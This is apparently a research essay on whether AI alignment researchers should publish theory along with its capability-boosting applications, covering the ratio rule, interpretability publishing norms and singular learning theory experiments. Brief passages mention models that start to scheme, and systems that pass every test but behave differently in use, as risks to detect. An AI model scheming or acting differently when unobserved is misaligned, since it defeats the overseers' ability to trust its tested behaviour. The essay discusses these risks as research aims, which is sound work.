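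Soares now wants governments to restrict what other people publish. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Why a research ban?* proposes making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. The page includes an unsourced guess that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Its reasoning, which resembles that of 2018, is that nobody knows how many more breakthroughs AI systems need before they can build smarter ones themselves, and it could be one or five. Unlike MIRI's policy, which applied only to MIRI, a law would also bind people who disagree with Soares.

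The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would place more detailed restrictions on research. They report an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so limits on computing hardware alone would gradually stop working. They also cite an estimate that a single idea, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Soares commented on an earlier version, though Scher and colleagues note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the report.

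MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty under which an international body would monitor some research and prohibit other research, including methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose systems. One precedent the *Summary* cites is the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which classifies certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment it exists. That doctrine resembles nondisclosed-by-default, but the treaty explicitly permits research by default, except for research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

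These categories depend on what research does rather than its purpose, so they could cover an alignment method that made training much cheaper. An insight like probability theory would probably be allowed, because nobody would yet know its uses. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had many years of success and an established consensus about which methods work. That consensus would be hard to reach if researchers followed Leake's advice and kept their ideas to themselves.

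## The case for publishing theory together with its uses

Most people who favor publishing a theory's uses along with the theory accept that doing so will sometimes help capabilities. They think withholding the uses isn't justified, because a theory does too little for alignment if nobody knows how to use it. Some would also rather see AI built from published theory than without it, even if that means AI arrives sooner.

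### Somebody has to use it

The commenter who told Wentworth that obscurity was self-defeating didn't expect to build an aligned AGI alone, so their theory could matter only if whoever builds AGI uses it. Even if the commenter joined that project, the work would have to be well enough known to attract money and talent. Other people would also have to extend the theory, and many of those who could are computer scientists outside the field. Some of them want fame and status, as the commenter admitted to wanting, and won't join a field that avoids both.

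Wentworth replied that a theory doesn't have to spread widely to reach people who know what to look for. Someone who thinks carefully about alignment will probably ask how an AI system's values might drift and look for work on it. A researcher who is just pushing towards AGI probably won't ask. The commenter granted this but could imagine a group that would use alignment research only if it were famous, and would otherwise build an unaligned system. They also conceded that such a group might be too badly run for this to help.

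The commenter thought their own research needed closer to 10 people than 1,000, though the open problems might multiply, and a later phase might need neuroscientists or hardware engineers. Being well known would help attract the best 10.

This is a good argument against permanent obscurity, but a theorist could stay obscure until the theory is finished and then explain its uses to the builders. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, so she could do this privately. She would then have told the people best able to use the theory for capabilities, while nobody else could check whether it does what she claims. The builders might also ignore her. If practitioners ignore untested theories, as Wentworth says, publishing one is fairly safe but also unlikely to make anyone's AI system safer.

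Another commenter expected that training future AI systems on the forum's posts would do more good than harm, because it could make the systems better at alignment research relative to capabilities research. Others thought the effect was too small to worry about.

### A faster route that may be safer

The commenter who objected to obscurity accepted that their work might bring AGI sooner. They still thought AGI was more likely to go well if its capabilities came from theoretical insight rather than trial and error, especially if the same insights helped with alignment. They were by no means confident in this reasoning, and they tried to discourage people from using the work for capabilities.

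Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* explains more fully what is wrong with trial and error. Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of agents, says that enough brute-force search will eventually produce highly capable agents, as evolution produced the human brain. The search has no similar tendency to produce agents with human values, which are a tiny fraction of the values an agent could have. Developers could therefore build very capable agents long before they understand how to align them. She says that people found most of the details that make today's neural networks work by trial and error, and that nobody has a good theory of why they work.

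Kosoy doesn't publish everything, though. When the interviewer asked what might follow today's language models, she declined to speculate about what would make AI more powerful, because "it's not good information to have out there". She still explains openly what her theory is for and continues to publish it. Her forum page lists a paper from April 2025 and a post from February 2025 gauging interest in a mentorship programme. Her practice is closer to Wentworth's rule than to publishing every use she can think of.

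Even if theory is the better route, a single publication may not move anyone onto it. Let A be the chance of a good outcome if AGI's builders rely on theory, and B the chance if they rely on trial and error. If publishing the uses raises the probability that they take the first route by m, and the earlier arrival of AGI lowers the chance of a good outcome by d, publishing helps when

m(A − B) > d

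With A at 50%, B at 20% and m at two percentage points, the gain is 0.6 points. Although the theoretical route is far better in this example, publishing does more harm than good if the loss from hurrying exceeds 0.6 points. The value of m also depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Kosoy expects it to be several decades away, which would leave time to finish a theory and build something with it. If it is only a few years away, m may be close to zero.

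Builders may also combine theory with trial and error. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discuss superposition, the way a neural network packs more concepts into its numbers than it seems to have room for. A breakthrough in understanding it might make language models cheaper to run and easier to interpret, which could be better than getting the same capabilities through scale and guesswork. But they think engineers would probably soon modify the new designs by trial and error and make them harder to interpret again. James Payor commented on their post that someone who builds an AGI out of well-understood components still doesn't understand the AGI. In that case the theory would have sped up trial and error without replacing it.

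### Judging a theory by what it is for

A reviewer can check the proof of a theorem about prediction errors without learning whether the theorem matters. But a funder has to choose between it and many other correct theorems, and a student has to decide whether to spend a year on it. If the author says the theorem might help a classifier flag strange photographs, all three can ask whether it would, and one of them may know a simpler method.

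Hobbhahn and Chan make a similar case for publishing at all. Newcomers and people with few connections can't read documents that circulate only among friends. Publications also help an organisation look legitimate to grantmakers, and authors who expect outsiders to read their work try harder to make it clear and robust. Not all of these benefits depend on stating a use, and few depend on a demonstration. A theorist could explain the application to a funder in confidence, but not to newcomers, because she doesn't know who they are.

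UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes a paragraph on why each group of problems matters. For example, the institute wants a theory of how networks change during training because someone who could forecast when a model will start to scheme could intervene before it does any harm. It warns that without such a theory, developers are building AGI by trial and error and hoping for the best. The institute also proposes uses for other people's theory, citing Kosoy's work in a request for mathematical guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware companies actually use. If theorists leave out the applications of their work, a government may supply them instead.

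Stating a theory's alignment use doesn't prevent other uses. The same agenda includes research on why some learning rates and batch sizes (settings that control training) work better than others, and on what determines how quickly models improve with size and computation. Good answers might make training more predictable, which is the institute's aim, but a company could also use them to train a stronger model for the same money.

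Authors can also exaggerate uses. In a forum discussion of academic publishing, one researcher said that academics complain all the time about colleagues who make results sound misleadingly original and important. A funder who relies on stated uses will sometimes reward the researchers who are best at describing them.

### Bringing in academics

In *Publish or Perish*, a 2023 forum post, David Krueger urged alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics. Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, had asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the magazine Transformer, reports that they told him everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write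 them. Following Krueger's advice would usually mean publishing the links between theory and applications, because machine learning conferences tend to want a method and some evidence that it works.

One reply came from an alignment researcher who writes about neuroscience. He distinguished between figuring things out, explaining them to people worried about AI risk, and explaining them to machine learning researchers. He leaned towards thinking that the field already put too much effort, at the margin, into the last of these, although no effort would be too little. He thought that getting a paper into a conference would, for some projects, at least halve the time left for everything else. He said that people in computer science departments were already bringing ideas to machine learning researchers, and that a blog post without jargon might reach as many readers in far less time. He wrote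 such posts for neuroscientists and emailed them directly. Researchers sometimes told him that he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their published paper closely.

A commenter answered that publication is a public good, so researchers who consider only how it affects themselves will do too little of it. If a paper would take three months to write and save its author one, she won't write it, even if it would also save ten other people a month each. The commenter added that few people contact strangers as energetically as the neuroscience writer does. Researchers who never submit their work to outsiders can easily mistake duplicated or half-finished ideas for progress.

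This dispute is more about conference papers than secrecy. The neuroscience writer wanted outsiders to understand his ideas and thought blog posts were an easier way to explain them. A blog post that explains what a theory is for also links the theory to its application, so even if he is right about conferences, that is no reason to leave out the application.

A more serious problem is what the new recruits would work on. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who had students at the University of Melbourne moving into alignment, wanted to recruit academics aggressively. He expected his colleagues to choose whatever was interesting or high-status, and to gravitate towards dual-use work. He would still count this as progress, because they were already publishing many papers that the forum might call capabilities research. He also thought that enough recruits would weaken the forum's influence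 over what people publish. Payor opposed seeking prestige from capabilities researchers, because they give the most prestige to work that helps them. He would rather hold workshops and choose whom to invite.

Which of them is right depends partly on what the recruits would otherwise have worked on. If a researcher switches from pure capabilities work to dual-use work, alignment probably gains. But a student who takes up dual-use work instead of number theory adds some capabilities research that nobody would otherwise have done.

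Recruitment has also become easier since 2023. Transformer quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, who calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia isn't short of students. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. In his introduction to an interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, Wiblin says that interpretability grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. Published demonstrations may have caused some of that growth, but so may general excitement about AI. Universities now most lack money and access to the strongest models, which links can't supply. But links could help with Transformer's other complaint, that too few outsiders examine the field's ideas.

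### Effects too indirect to follow

Hobbhahn and Chan also collected opinions from other researchers. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, told them he wanted interpretability to be a large and thriving field. Such a field would have to include academics excited about advancing capabilities, so he regarded "do no harm" as an unrealistic standard. He was concerned about direct effects on capabilities, but thought it too hard and too paralysing to worry about indirect ones, such as someone building on a fundamental insight or joining the field and later doing something harmful. He especially wanted newcomers to worry much less.

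He made an exception for results that would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of how models work. Authors should think about those before publishing. One direct effect that concerned him was that two capabilities papers had cited induction heads, a mechanism inside language models, as a motivation. But he cared more about which research people choose to do. He said that if publishing a result would do direct harm, the work was probably not worth doing.

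Another respondent, who gave only the name Richard, was even less worried. He thought publishing almost all research of this kind was straightforwardly good, and he considered the issue a very low priority. He assumed that people who objected were mostly following a moral rule rather than estimating consequences.

Both men were talking about interpretability, where theory is hard to separate from its link to applications because the findings usually come from real networks. Nanda's reasoning would also allow publishing theory that is more abstract, since almost all of that theory's effects are indirect.

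An effect that is hard to trace can still be large, and the benefits Nanda hopes for are also indirect. It is odd for an author to count the chance that a newcomer will use her paper to align a system but ignore the chance that another will use it to build a stronger one. Nanda has a reason to treat the two differently, since he thinks that getting good at interpretability is crucial to alignment and that the field is far better on balance than most capabilities work. This judgment about the whole field may be easier to make than one about each paper.

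One commenter argued that almost no individual has a substantial effect on capabilities. Another replied that many people follow the same norms, and guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%. The first agreed that norms could matter a good deal, but pointed out that they would also affect interpretability, and thought the proposed caution would do more harm than good. Neither had data, but if they are right about scale, it may be worth estimating the effect for the whole field even if it is too small for one author to track.

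Lucius, another of Hobbhahn and Chan's respondents, instead concluded from the uncertainty that researchers should establish confidentiality agreements before they needed them. He thought alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He saw a high risk that such understanding would lead to very large capability gains. Nanda also said that the field should plan for success, but he didn't think this called for secrecy now.

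Nanda's exception may matter more today than it did in 2023. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team at Google DeepMind describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, and using measurable tasks to check progress. A technique shown to improve a model's behaviour on a task is more likely to help a capabilities researcher directly than an explanation of one small mechanism is.

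### Methods that companies would want anyway

A company with competitors may be reluctant to use a safety method that makes its product worse. Some alignment researchers therefore look for methods that inherently improve both safety and performance. Anyone who wanted the most capable system would then have a selfish reason to choose the safer design. If c is the change in performance that a method causes, and s is the performance a company will sacrifice for safety, the company adopts the method when

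c + s > 0

A company willing to give up two points of performance for safety won't adopt a method that loses three. If the method gains a point, even a company that cares nothing for safety will use it. But the company first has to learn how the method affects performance, and it usually learns this only after somebody publishes a demonstration. Researchers who followed Wentworth's rule would withhold the result most likely to get such a method adopted.

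Some researchers want interpretability to produce more gains in model performance. A Stanford researcher argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that close study of attention, which lets a language model relate different parts of a text, has led to many fundamental improvements. He wants methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Such methods would attract companies, but better performance doesn't by itself make a model safer.

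This argument holds only if a method inherently improves both safety and performance, because a company that can separate the two gains may keep only the performance gain. It could, for instance, use random network distillation to encourage exploration but never to make a system cautious. The forum writers who proposed looking for methods that improve both conceded that getting capabilities out of alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a related objection to making AI systems better at conceptual reasoning so that they can help with safety: the problems that hold back alignment also hold back capabilities.

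Nanda thought that using interpretability to guide RLHF, for example, could easily boost capabilities as well as alignment. He thought researchers should test it, partly because it might instead break the interpretability tools and make a model's failures subtler. If a test showed that it did, publishing the result could stop a company from relying on a method that only appeared to work.

Many existing methods don't present this difficulty. Stephen Casper, another of Hobbhahn and Chan's respondents, pointed out that techniques for making a network more interpretable often make it worse at its task, and thought it might be especially important to publish those techniques. They are unlikely to speed up capabilities, but companies also have less reason to use them. Companies would most readily adopt methods that raise performance, and publishing demonstrations of those methods carries the most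 risk.

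## The case for deciding project by project

A researcher who decides project by project can publish one result with its application and keep another private, without settling whether alignment theory in general is dangerous. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan argue that no general answer fits even their own branch of interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. They think the decision depends mainly on how easily a piece of work advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities.

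### From one more circuit to a foundational insight

Hobbhahn and Chan consider further evidence for an earlier finding the least risky kind of result. An example is the discovery of another circuit, a group of components in a network that together perform an identifiable step. Detection techniques such as probing rank somewhat higher on their scale. In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier on a network's internal numbers to test whether it can detect, for example, when the network is processing a false statement. Foundational insights into how networks work rank as the riskiest, because they can lead to major changes in how people design or train networks.

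The ranking is a rough guide, as its two authors acknowledge. Random network distillation, for example, can be used to recognise unfamiliar inputs. That makes it a detection technique, which would rank fairly low, but it began as a way to help learning systems explore. The ranking also leaves out how much a result would help alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan expect better interpretability tools to help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they help alignment. If so, the riskiest results are also the ones alignment researchers most need.

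An author can use the ranking to decide where to spend her time. Most results matter little, but a few, such as the design of the transformer, matter enormously. Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that a few publishing decisions will have most of the effect, so an author who has published five minor findings without harm has learned little about what a major one would do. They advise caution by default, since nobody can unpublish a result, but they tell beginners working without a mentor not to worry much about a first project.

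One commenter on their post would reverse the default, so that a researcher withholds something only if she has a specific suspicion about it. The commenter thought most of the considerations in the post were small. A physicist who suspects that fission could produce a bomb may have a reason not to publish, but withholding all her work because it might vaguely help somebody make a bomb achieves nothing. Both sides would keep an obviously dangerous result private, but they disagree about results whose uses nobody can foresee, which probably include most theory.

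In the same discussion, someone asked whether to publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a network in plain terms. The commenter wasn't sure, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up interpretability, and this tool would leave little of that work to do. Whether to publish the same kind of result can therefore depend on how close a field is to its goal.

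### Where a result lands

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2023 thinking of research as the technology tree in a strategy game. Players unlock one technology after another, and they unlock each one faster if they already have more of the technologies it builds on. The tree ends in several kinds of superintelligent AI, some of which turn out well and some badly. As soon as anyone unlocks one of these, the hastiest researchers start to build it. The aim is to reach a good one first, but other players want profit, knowledge for its own sake, or whichever superintelligence is nearest.

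On this view, whether a result is helpful or harmful depends on its context. A robustness method, which keeps a system reliable on unusual inputs, might be a step towards an aligned system or the last thing somebody needs to build a dangerous one. Steiner suggests that authors ask whether other people would also like to use their result, and how those people would use it for purposes unrelated to alignment.

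Other people mostly want from RLHF what its inventors wanted, a system that does as people ask. Steiner finds this partly reassuring, because a method clever enough to make a bad AI feasible in this way should also be clever enough to help build a good one. He still worries that RLHF makes larger models more profitable before anyone knows how to align them. The case of robustness is less reassuring, because someone could take that one component and ignore the rest of the alignment plan.

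Steiner also doubts that alignment researchers can count on their work being a negligible share of their field's. He found only 50 or so papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML 2022, one of the main machine learning conferences, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that year's work on the topic there. Most of those papers concerned present-day applications, and he guesses that a researcher who works on robustness for much more powerful systems has the equivalent of about ten competitors. If so, the head-count argument against Leake understates how much safety researchers might contribute to capabilities, because it assumes that they contribute in proportion to their numbers.

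Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues that the safety of a technical advance depends on who receives it. A system that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build unsafe AGI, and a truthful system will answer that user's questions. He offers no simple test and says researchers must work out who will get their ideas and what those people will do with them.

On this view, the decision depends partly on the audience, so Hobbhahn and Chan treat a private document, a forum post and a conference paper as different acts. One company might use a detector to call in a human reviewer, while another might use it to make a learner explore. An author who knows which company she is talking to can decide better than one who knows only what the detector does.

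### The ratio rule

A commenter on Steiner's post recalled a cruder picture that Critch had described in conversation. In it, AI research fills two fuel tanks, one for capabilities and one for alignment, and many results add to both. Everyone loses if the capabilities tank fills first.

A simple rule for publication follows from this picture. Suppose the world gains alignment progress at a rate α and capabilities at a rate κ, and dangerous AI arrives once capabilities have risen by a further K. If nothing else changes, it arrives after K/κ years, and by then the world has made αK/κ of alignment progress. Now someone publishes a result that immediately adds a to alignment and c to capabilities. Only K − c remains, so the AI arrives after (K − c)/κ years. Alignment progress by then is

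a + α(K − c)/κ = αK/κ + a − (α/κ)c

Publishing produces a net change of a − (α/κ)c. If the result helps capabilities at all, publishing is worthwhile when a/c exceeds α/κ.

Suppose alignment advances by α = 1 unit a year and capabilities by κ = 10, and AI arrives after K = 100 more units of capabilities. AI is then ten years away, and α/κ is 0.1. Without the publication, alignment will gain 10 units in that time. Publishing a result that adds 2 units to alignment and 10 to capabilities brings AI forward by a year, so alignment ends at 2 + 9 = 11, a gain of 1. If the result adds only 0.5 to alignment and still adds 10 to capabilities, alignment ends at 9.5, a loss of 0.5.

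The first result is worth publishing even though it helps capabilities five times as much as it helps alignment, because the world as a whole advances capabilities ten times as fast as alignment. So an author doesn't have to show that her work does more for alignment than for capabilities. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post made the same point, arguing that publishing looks very good for relative progress because so few people work on interpretability and so many work on capabilities.

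The bar is low because the world does so little alignment research that it loses little when a year of it disappears. The lost year is the last one before AI arrives, so the relevant α/κ is the ratio at that time. If alignment research is growing faster than capabilities research, the true bar is higher than the one calculated from today's figures.

The comparison also depends on what counts as alignment progress. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short forum post, applies it to RLHF, which it treats as both an alignment and a capabilities technique. The post's complaint is that RLHF speeds up AI too much for the alignment it provides. RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment a commercial product needs, but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. Someone who cares about the second kind should not count most of the first as alignment progress.

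### Counting only what the link adds

An author who has a theory and a demonstration should apply the rule to each separately, because she can publish one without the other. Suppose α/κ is still 0.1, and the theory adds 2 to alignment and 5 to capabilities, a net gain of 1.5. The demonstration adds another 0.5 to alignment and 10 to capabilities, a net loss of 0.5. An author who judged the paper as a whole would see a net gain of 1 and publish both parts, but publishing only the theory would gain 1.5.

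The opposite can happen with a theory that nobody can use without help. If the theory alone adds nothing to alignment and 1 to capabilities, publishing it loses 0.1. If the link adds another 3 to alignment and 10 to capabilities, publishing both gains 1.9. An author who stopped after evaluating the theory alone would miss this gain.

Both figures should also exclude whatever would have happened anyway. If another group will publish the same demonstration in six months, publishing it now gives people only six more months to use it, for both alignment and capabilities.

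### Where the rule fails

The rule is useful only if a/c differs between projects and authors can see the difference. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post doubted both. The commenter argued that the theory of neural networks doesn't split into one branch for making AI capable and another for aligning it, just as quantum mechanics doesn't split into one for bombs and another for reactors. Some insights may favour alignment slightly, but often nobody will know which until years after publication.

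If every project had the same ratio r, publishing would change alignment progress by c(r − α/κ), which would have the same sign for every project. Researchers should then publish everything or nothing, and would have no reason to judge each project separately. Casper observes that many interpretability techniques make a network worse at its task, which is evidence that the ratio varies, at least among existing methods. It may vary less among the deep theoretical results that the commenter had in mind.

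The rule also treats units of progress as interchangeable, but in Steiner's tree a modest result can be the last prerequisite for an entirely new kind of system. Steiner is therefore less worried about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that makes something possible for the first time.

Soares has a different objection, which is about time. He occasionally hears researchers say their work advances alignment more than capabilities, and he thinks most such work does more harm than good. Many people can work in parallel on some kinds of alignment research, such as observing how existing systems behave. Other research has to happen in sequence, because one person must spend years developing the right concepts before the next can start. In his toy example, alignment needs 25 years of sequential work and 900 years of parallel work. If AGI is 26 years away,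 a project that brings it forward by two years leaves only 24, so alignment fails even if the project completes all 900 years of parallel work.

The ratio rule would approve that project, because a is enormous. It therefore needs a second condition. If T is the number of years until AI arrives without the publication, and S is the number of years of sequential work still to do, then

T − c/κ ≥ S

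This seems to count heavily against publishing, but a publication can also reduce S. If one theorist's result saves the next theorist two years of work, publishing it helps on this count as long as it brings AI forward by less than two years. Most of the time saved probably comes from the theory. A demonstration speeds up the sequence mainly when theorists learn from it that one of their ideas is wrong, and at least some of them can learn that from private tests.

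Soares thinks more abstract theory is mostly sequential, pointing to fields such as quantum physics, where a generation may have to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone finds a better one. He views such research more favourably than mainstream work. But he warns that if unusual research shortens the time to AGI, it is more likely to shorten it by a lot, since nobody else was about to have the same idea. He would keep large advances of that sort unpublished.

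The numbers are also hard to estimate. The two results in the earlier example differ only in how much they add to alignment, 2 units against 0.5, and the break-even point is 1. An author who estimates 1 but could be off by a factor of two either way can't tell which result she has. Critch adds that even the sign of the capabilities term may be wrong, because AGI that arrives later might have more spare computing power to exploit.

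Authors are unlikely to make these guesses impartially. One commenter on Soares's argument said that most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach any conclusion they like and will tend to conclude that their own work is good. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* describes this happening at AI companies, where people who join to work on alignment look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a project just good enough to defend to their acquaintances. According to the post, people who have many ideas and don't mind dropping them are likely to choose better.

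### Singular learning theory, from theorem to measurement

Singular learning theory is a good test of the rule because researchers have published work on it at every stage from theorem to application. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about 20 years. It is part of Bayesian statistics, which spreads probability over all the possible settings of a model and shifts it towards the settings that best predict the data.

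The standard theorems about this process assume that any change to a model's settings changes its predictions, but this isn't true of neural networks. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that always outputs zero. Later parts of the network multiply that output by some number, which can take any value without changing the network's predictions.

Watanabe's learning coefficient, λ, measures this kind of slack. Suppose a network has ten adjustable numbers, and near its best setting the loss (its average error) rises like this:

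L = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₈²

The other two numbers, x₉ and x₁₀, can vary freely. In simple cases like this one, λ is half the number of squares, so here it is 4. If the loss depended on all ten numbers, λ would be 5. A solution with a lower λ gives the numbers more freedom to vary and counts as simpler.

The central theorem relates λ to what a Bayesian learner prefers. After n examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

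F = nL + λ log n

With few examples, a learner can favour a simple solution over a more accurate one. If two solutions fit the data equally well, only their complexity, λ, matters. The odds in favour of the simpler one are then roughly the number of examples raised to the power of the difference in λ. With 1,000 examples, a solution with a λ of 4 is favoured over one with a λ of 5 by about 1,000 to 1.

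Engineers can't do much with this, because they can calculate λ only in special cases and companies train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. The mathematician Daniel Murfet told Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that hardly anyone outside Watanabe's group had studied the subject in depth. Wentworth would predict this obscurity for a theory without a demonstration.

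Murfet and others then found a way to estimate λ in real networks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a trained network, let its numbers wander at random close to their final values, and record how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)

β controls how far the numbers move. In the example above, each square contributes an average rise of 1/(2nβ), so the eight squares contribute 8/(2nβ) and the estimate is 4, the correct value.

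Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to image classifiers, language models, and deep linear networks, a simplified kind for which the true λ can be calculated. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that the estimates matched the true values in linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Nobody has calculated the true value for any deep network of the kind people actually use, so estimates for those networks, which matter most, can't be checked this way. Murfet told Filan that it was a mystery why the method was so accurate even in the linear case.

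The estimator is an algorithm that comes with a demonstration, but it only takes a measurement. Murfet's group used it on a language model with three million parameters and found that training went through four or five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss alone. Someone could use such stages to catch a dangerous ability as it forms, and an engineer might use them to see which part of training is worth the money. Both would still need a way to act on what they saw, so the link probably added little to either side of the ratio. A forum post by Murfet summarizing 2024 reports that researchers had since extended the main techniques to models with billions of parameters.

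### Steering what a network learns

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, went from measuring networks to changing them. Their starting point is the susceptibility, which records how much some internal property of a network responds when a particular kind of training example gets slightly more weight. If χ is the table of all these responses, dh a small change in the weights on the examples, and dμ the change inside the network, then

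dμ = χ dh

This predicts what a change in the data will do. Wang and Murfet turn it round, so that they choose the internal change first and calculate the data that should produce it:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

The symbol χ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the desired result. If the table had only one entry, 2, a desired change of 0.1 would require 0.05 of extra weight.

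Their first experiment used the three-million-parameter language model in which Murfet's group had found the stages of training. It targeted the induction circuit, which lets a model complete a pair of words the same way as before when the first word recurs. They multiplied the weight on the relevant pieces of text by zero, one, two or four, and trained four new models of the same design at each setting. At zero, the circuit barely formed. At two and four, it formed sooner and became stronger. Ordinary models usually relied mainly on one attention head (a component that draws on earlier text) for this task, while models at the highest setting often relied on three.

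In the second experiment, networks learned to tell whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get a perfect score in training either by correctly checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Wang and Murfet then tested the networks on the omitted kind of string to see which rule each had learned. Networks trained on the original data scored an average of 0.31 on these strings, because most of them counted.

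Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that should make one rule more complex (a higher λ), so that networks would be less likely to learn it. When they added examples that were hard for the nesting rule, all 100 new networks learned to count, and the average score fell to 0.004. Examples chosen to be hard for the counting rule raised it to 0.497, so the method was more reliable at producing counting, the wrong rule, than nesting. The examples meant to raise λ for counting instead lowered it for both rules, but much more for nesting, which still favored nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for the theory, which describes very small changes.

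The bracket task is a small version of a real alignment problem, in which two systems pass every test and then behave differently in use. A way to choose between them with ordinary training data would increase *a* substantially. The induction experiment is more evenly balanced between safety and capabilities. Its two applications differ by a minus sign, as with random network distillation. A safety researcher would want to prevent a circuit for a dangerous ability from forming, while a capabilities researcher would want a circuit for a useful ability to form early.

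Hoogland, who directs Timaeus, the research organisation where Wang and Murfet work, acknowledges this. He said in his 2025 talk that "alignment techniques are capability techniques", because in practice people align models by applying ordinary training methods to different data. For example, training on automatically checked mathematics improves a model's reasoning, while RLHF trains it on people's preferences. He hopes a mature theory will let developers specify a system's values and capabilities together, much as materials scientists can sometimes specify the properties of a substance.

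If he is right, nobody will be able to publish the complete method for values without also publishing it for capabilities. The ratio would then depend on what developers lack. If they can already get the capabilities they want by spending more on computers, but have no way to get the values they want, patterning would help alignment more than capabilities. The experiments are still far from either use, since they used a tiny model with three million parameters and nobody has shown that the method works on a large one. But a new way to decide what networks learn is near the top of Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking.

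### How Timaeus decides

Before the work on patterning appeared, Filan asked Murfet whether singular learning theory might do more for capabilities than for alignment. Murfet said he had discussed this with many people but was still very uncertain how to calculate the trade-off, and that his answer might look extremely foolish in six months. He said experiments tend to yield about as much insight as researchers put into them, while a theoretical advance can explain many things at once.

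Murfet thought the main question was whether capabilities research would get stuck. If existing methods can lead to dangerous AI without any deeper insight, theory makes little difference to when it arrives, and Murfet wasn't very concerned about publishing it. But if progress stalls because something fundamental is missing, a better theory of learning could supply it, and engineers could use that theory to design better networks. Filan pointed out that alignment might get stuck too. If only alignment needs theory, the theory is clearly worth having, and if only capabilities research needs it, the world would be better off without it. When both or neither need it, researchers have to think harder about relative rates, as in the ratio rule.

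Murfet believed that progress in capabilities had so far needed essentially no theory, but that alignment might well need it. He said it would be extremely embarrassing to face disaster and then discover that fairly few people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years. So he favoured going ahead, and would reconsider if progress in capabilities stalled and theory seemed likely to restart it.

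That condition may come too late to do much good. By the time a plateau is visible, years of theory will already be public, and a plateau is when capabilities researchers would start searching old papers for ideas. Like Byrnes's rocket builder, who knows what the tiles are for, they would know what to use the theory for. Murfet could stop publishing new results at that point, but the old ones might contain most of what those researchers wanted.

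Timaeus said much the same about risk when it announced itself in 2023. It accepted that fundamental progress in its subject could speed up capabilities in the medium term, and it promised to have "institutional forms" for managing the risk by the end of its current round of research, but didn't describe them. When a commenter asked whether it would consider not publishing by default, Timaeus replied that its policy was already "not publish-by-default". It had judged that its current projects posed no significant capabilities risk, and it would keep deciding project by project. Unlike MIRI, it didn't say that results would stay private unless somebody made a case for releasing them. Another commenter favoured a strong presumption that such research should be published.

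Timaeus publishes a lot, including applications, whatever its written policy is now. It has advertised for a research lead whose duties include overseeing papers for major conferences and journals, and *Patterning* sets out the formulas, the weights and the training procedure. Murfet is also helping to start an academic journal for alignment. Outsiders can't tell from this how strict the decisions are, because they don't see what Timaeus has held back. Even if it has held nothing back, that could be because every project passed a careful test or because Timaeus never applied one.

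Researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team are starting a larger nonprofit called Resolution. Hoogland writes that it aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and will invest heavily in automating alignment research. He expects theory to make the automation more effective by helping researchers judge which automated projects are promising. If that works, α will rise, and each year before AI arrives will be worth more to alignment. Resolution's publications will then have to meet a higher standard than Timaeus's did, unless the same automation speeds up capabilities just as much.

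## Does leaving out the application slow anyone down?

An author who publishes a theorem but withholds its application makes the theorem less helpful to alignment. In return, she may delay other readers, who have to find the application themselves. Wentworth guessed that publishing every insight except a striking demonstration would shorten an outsider's wait by perhaps 20%, but he was thinking of human readers. AI systems now do part of the work of turning papers into programs, sometimes for a few dollars a paper.

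### Knowing which ideas work

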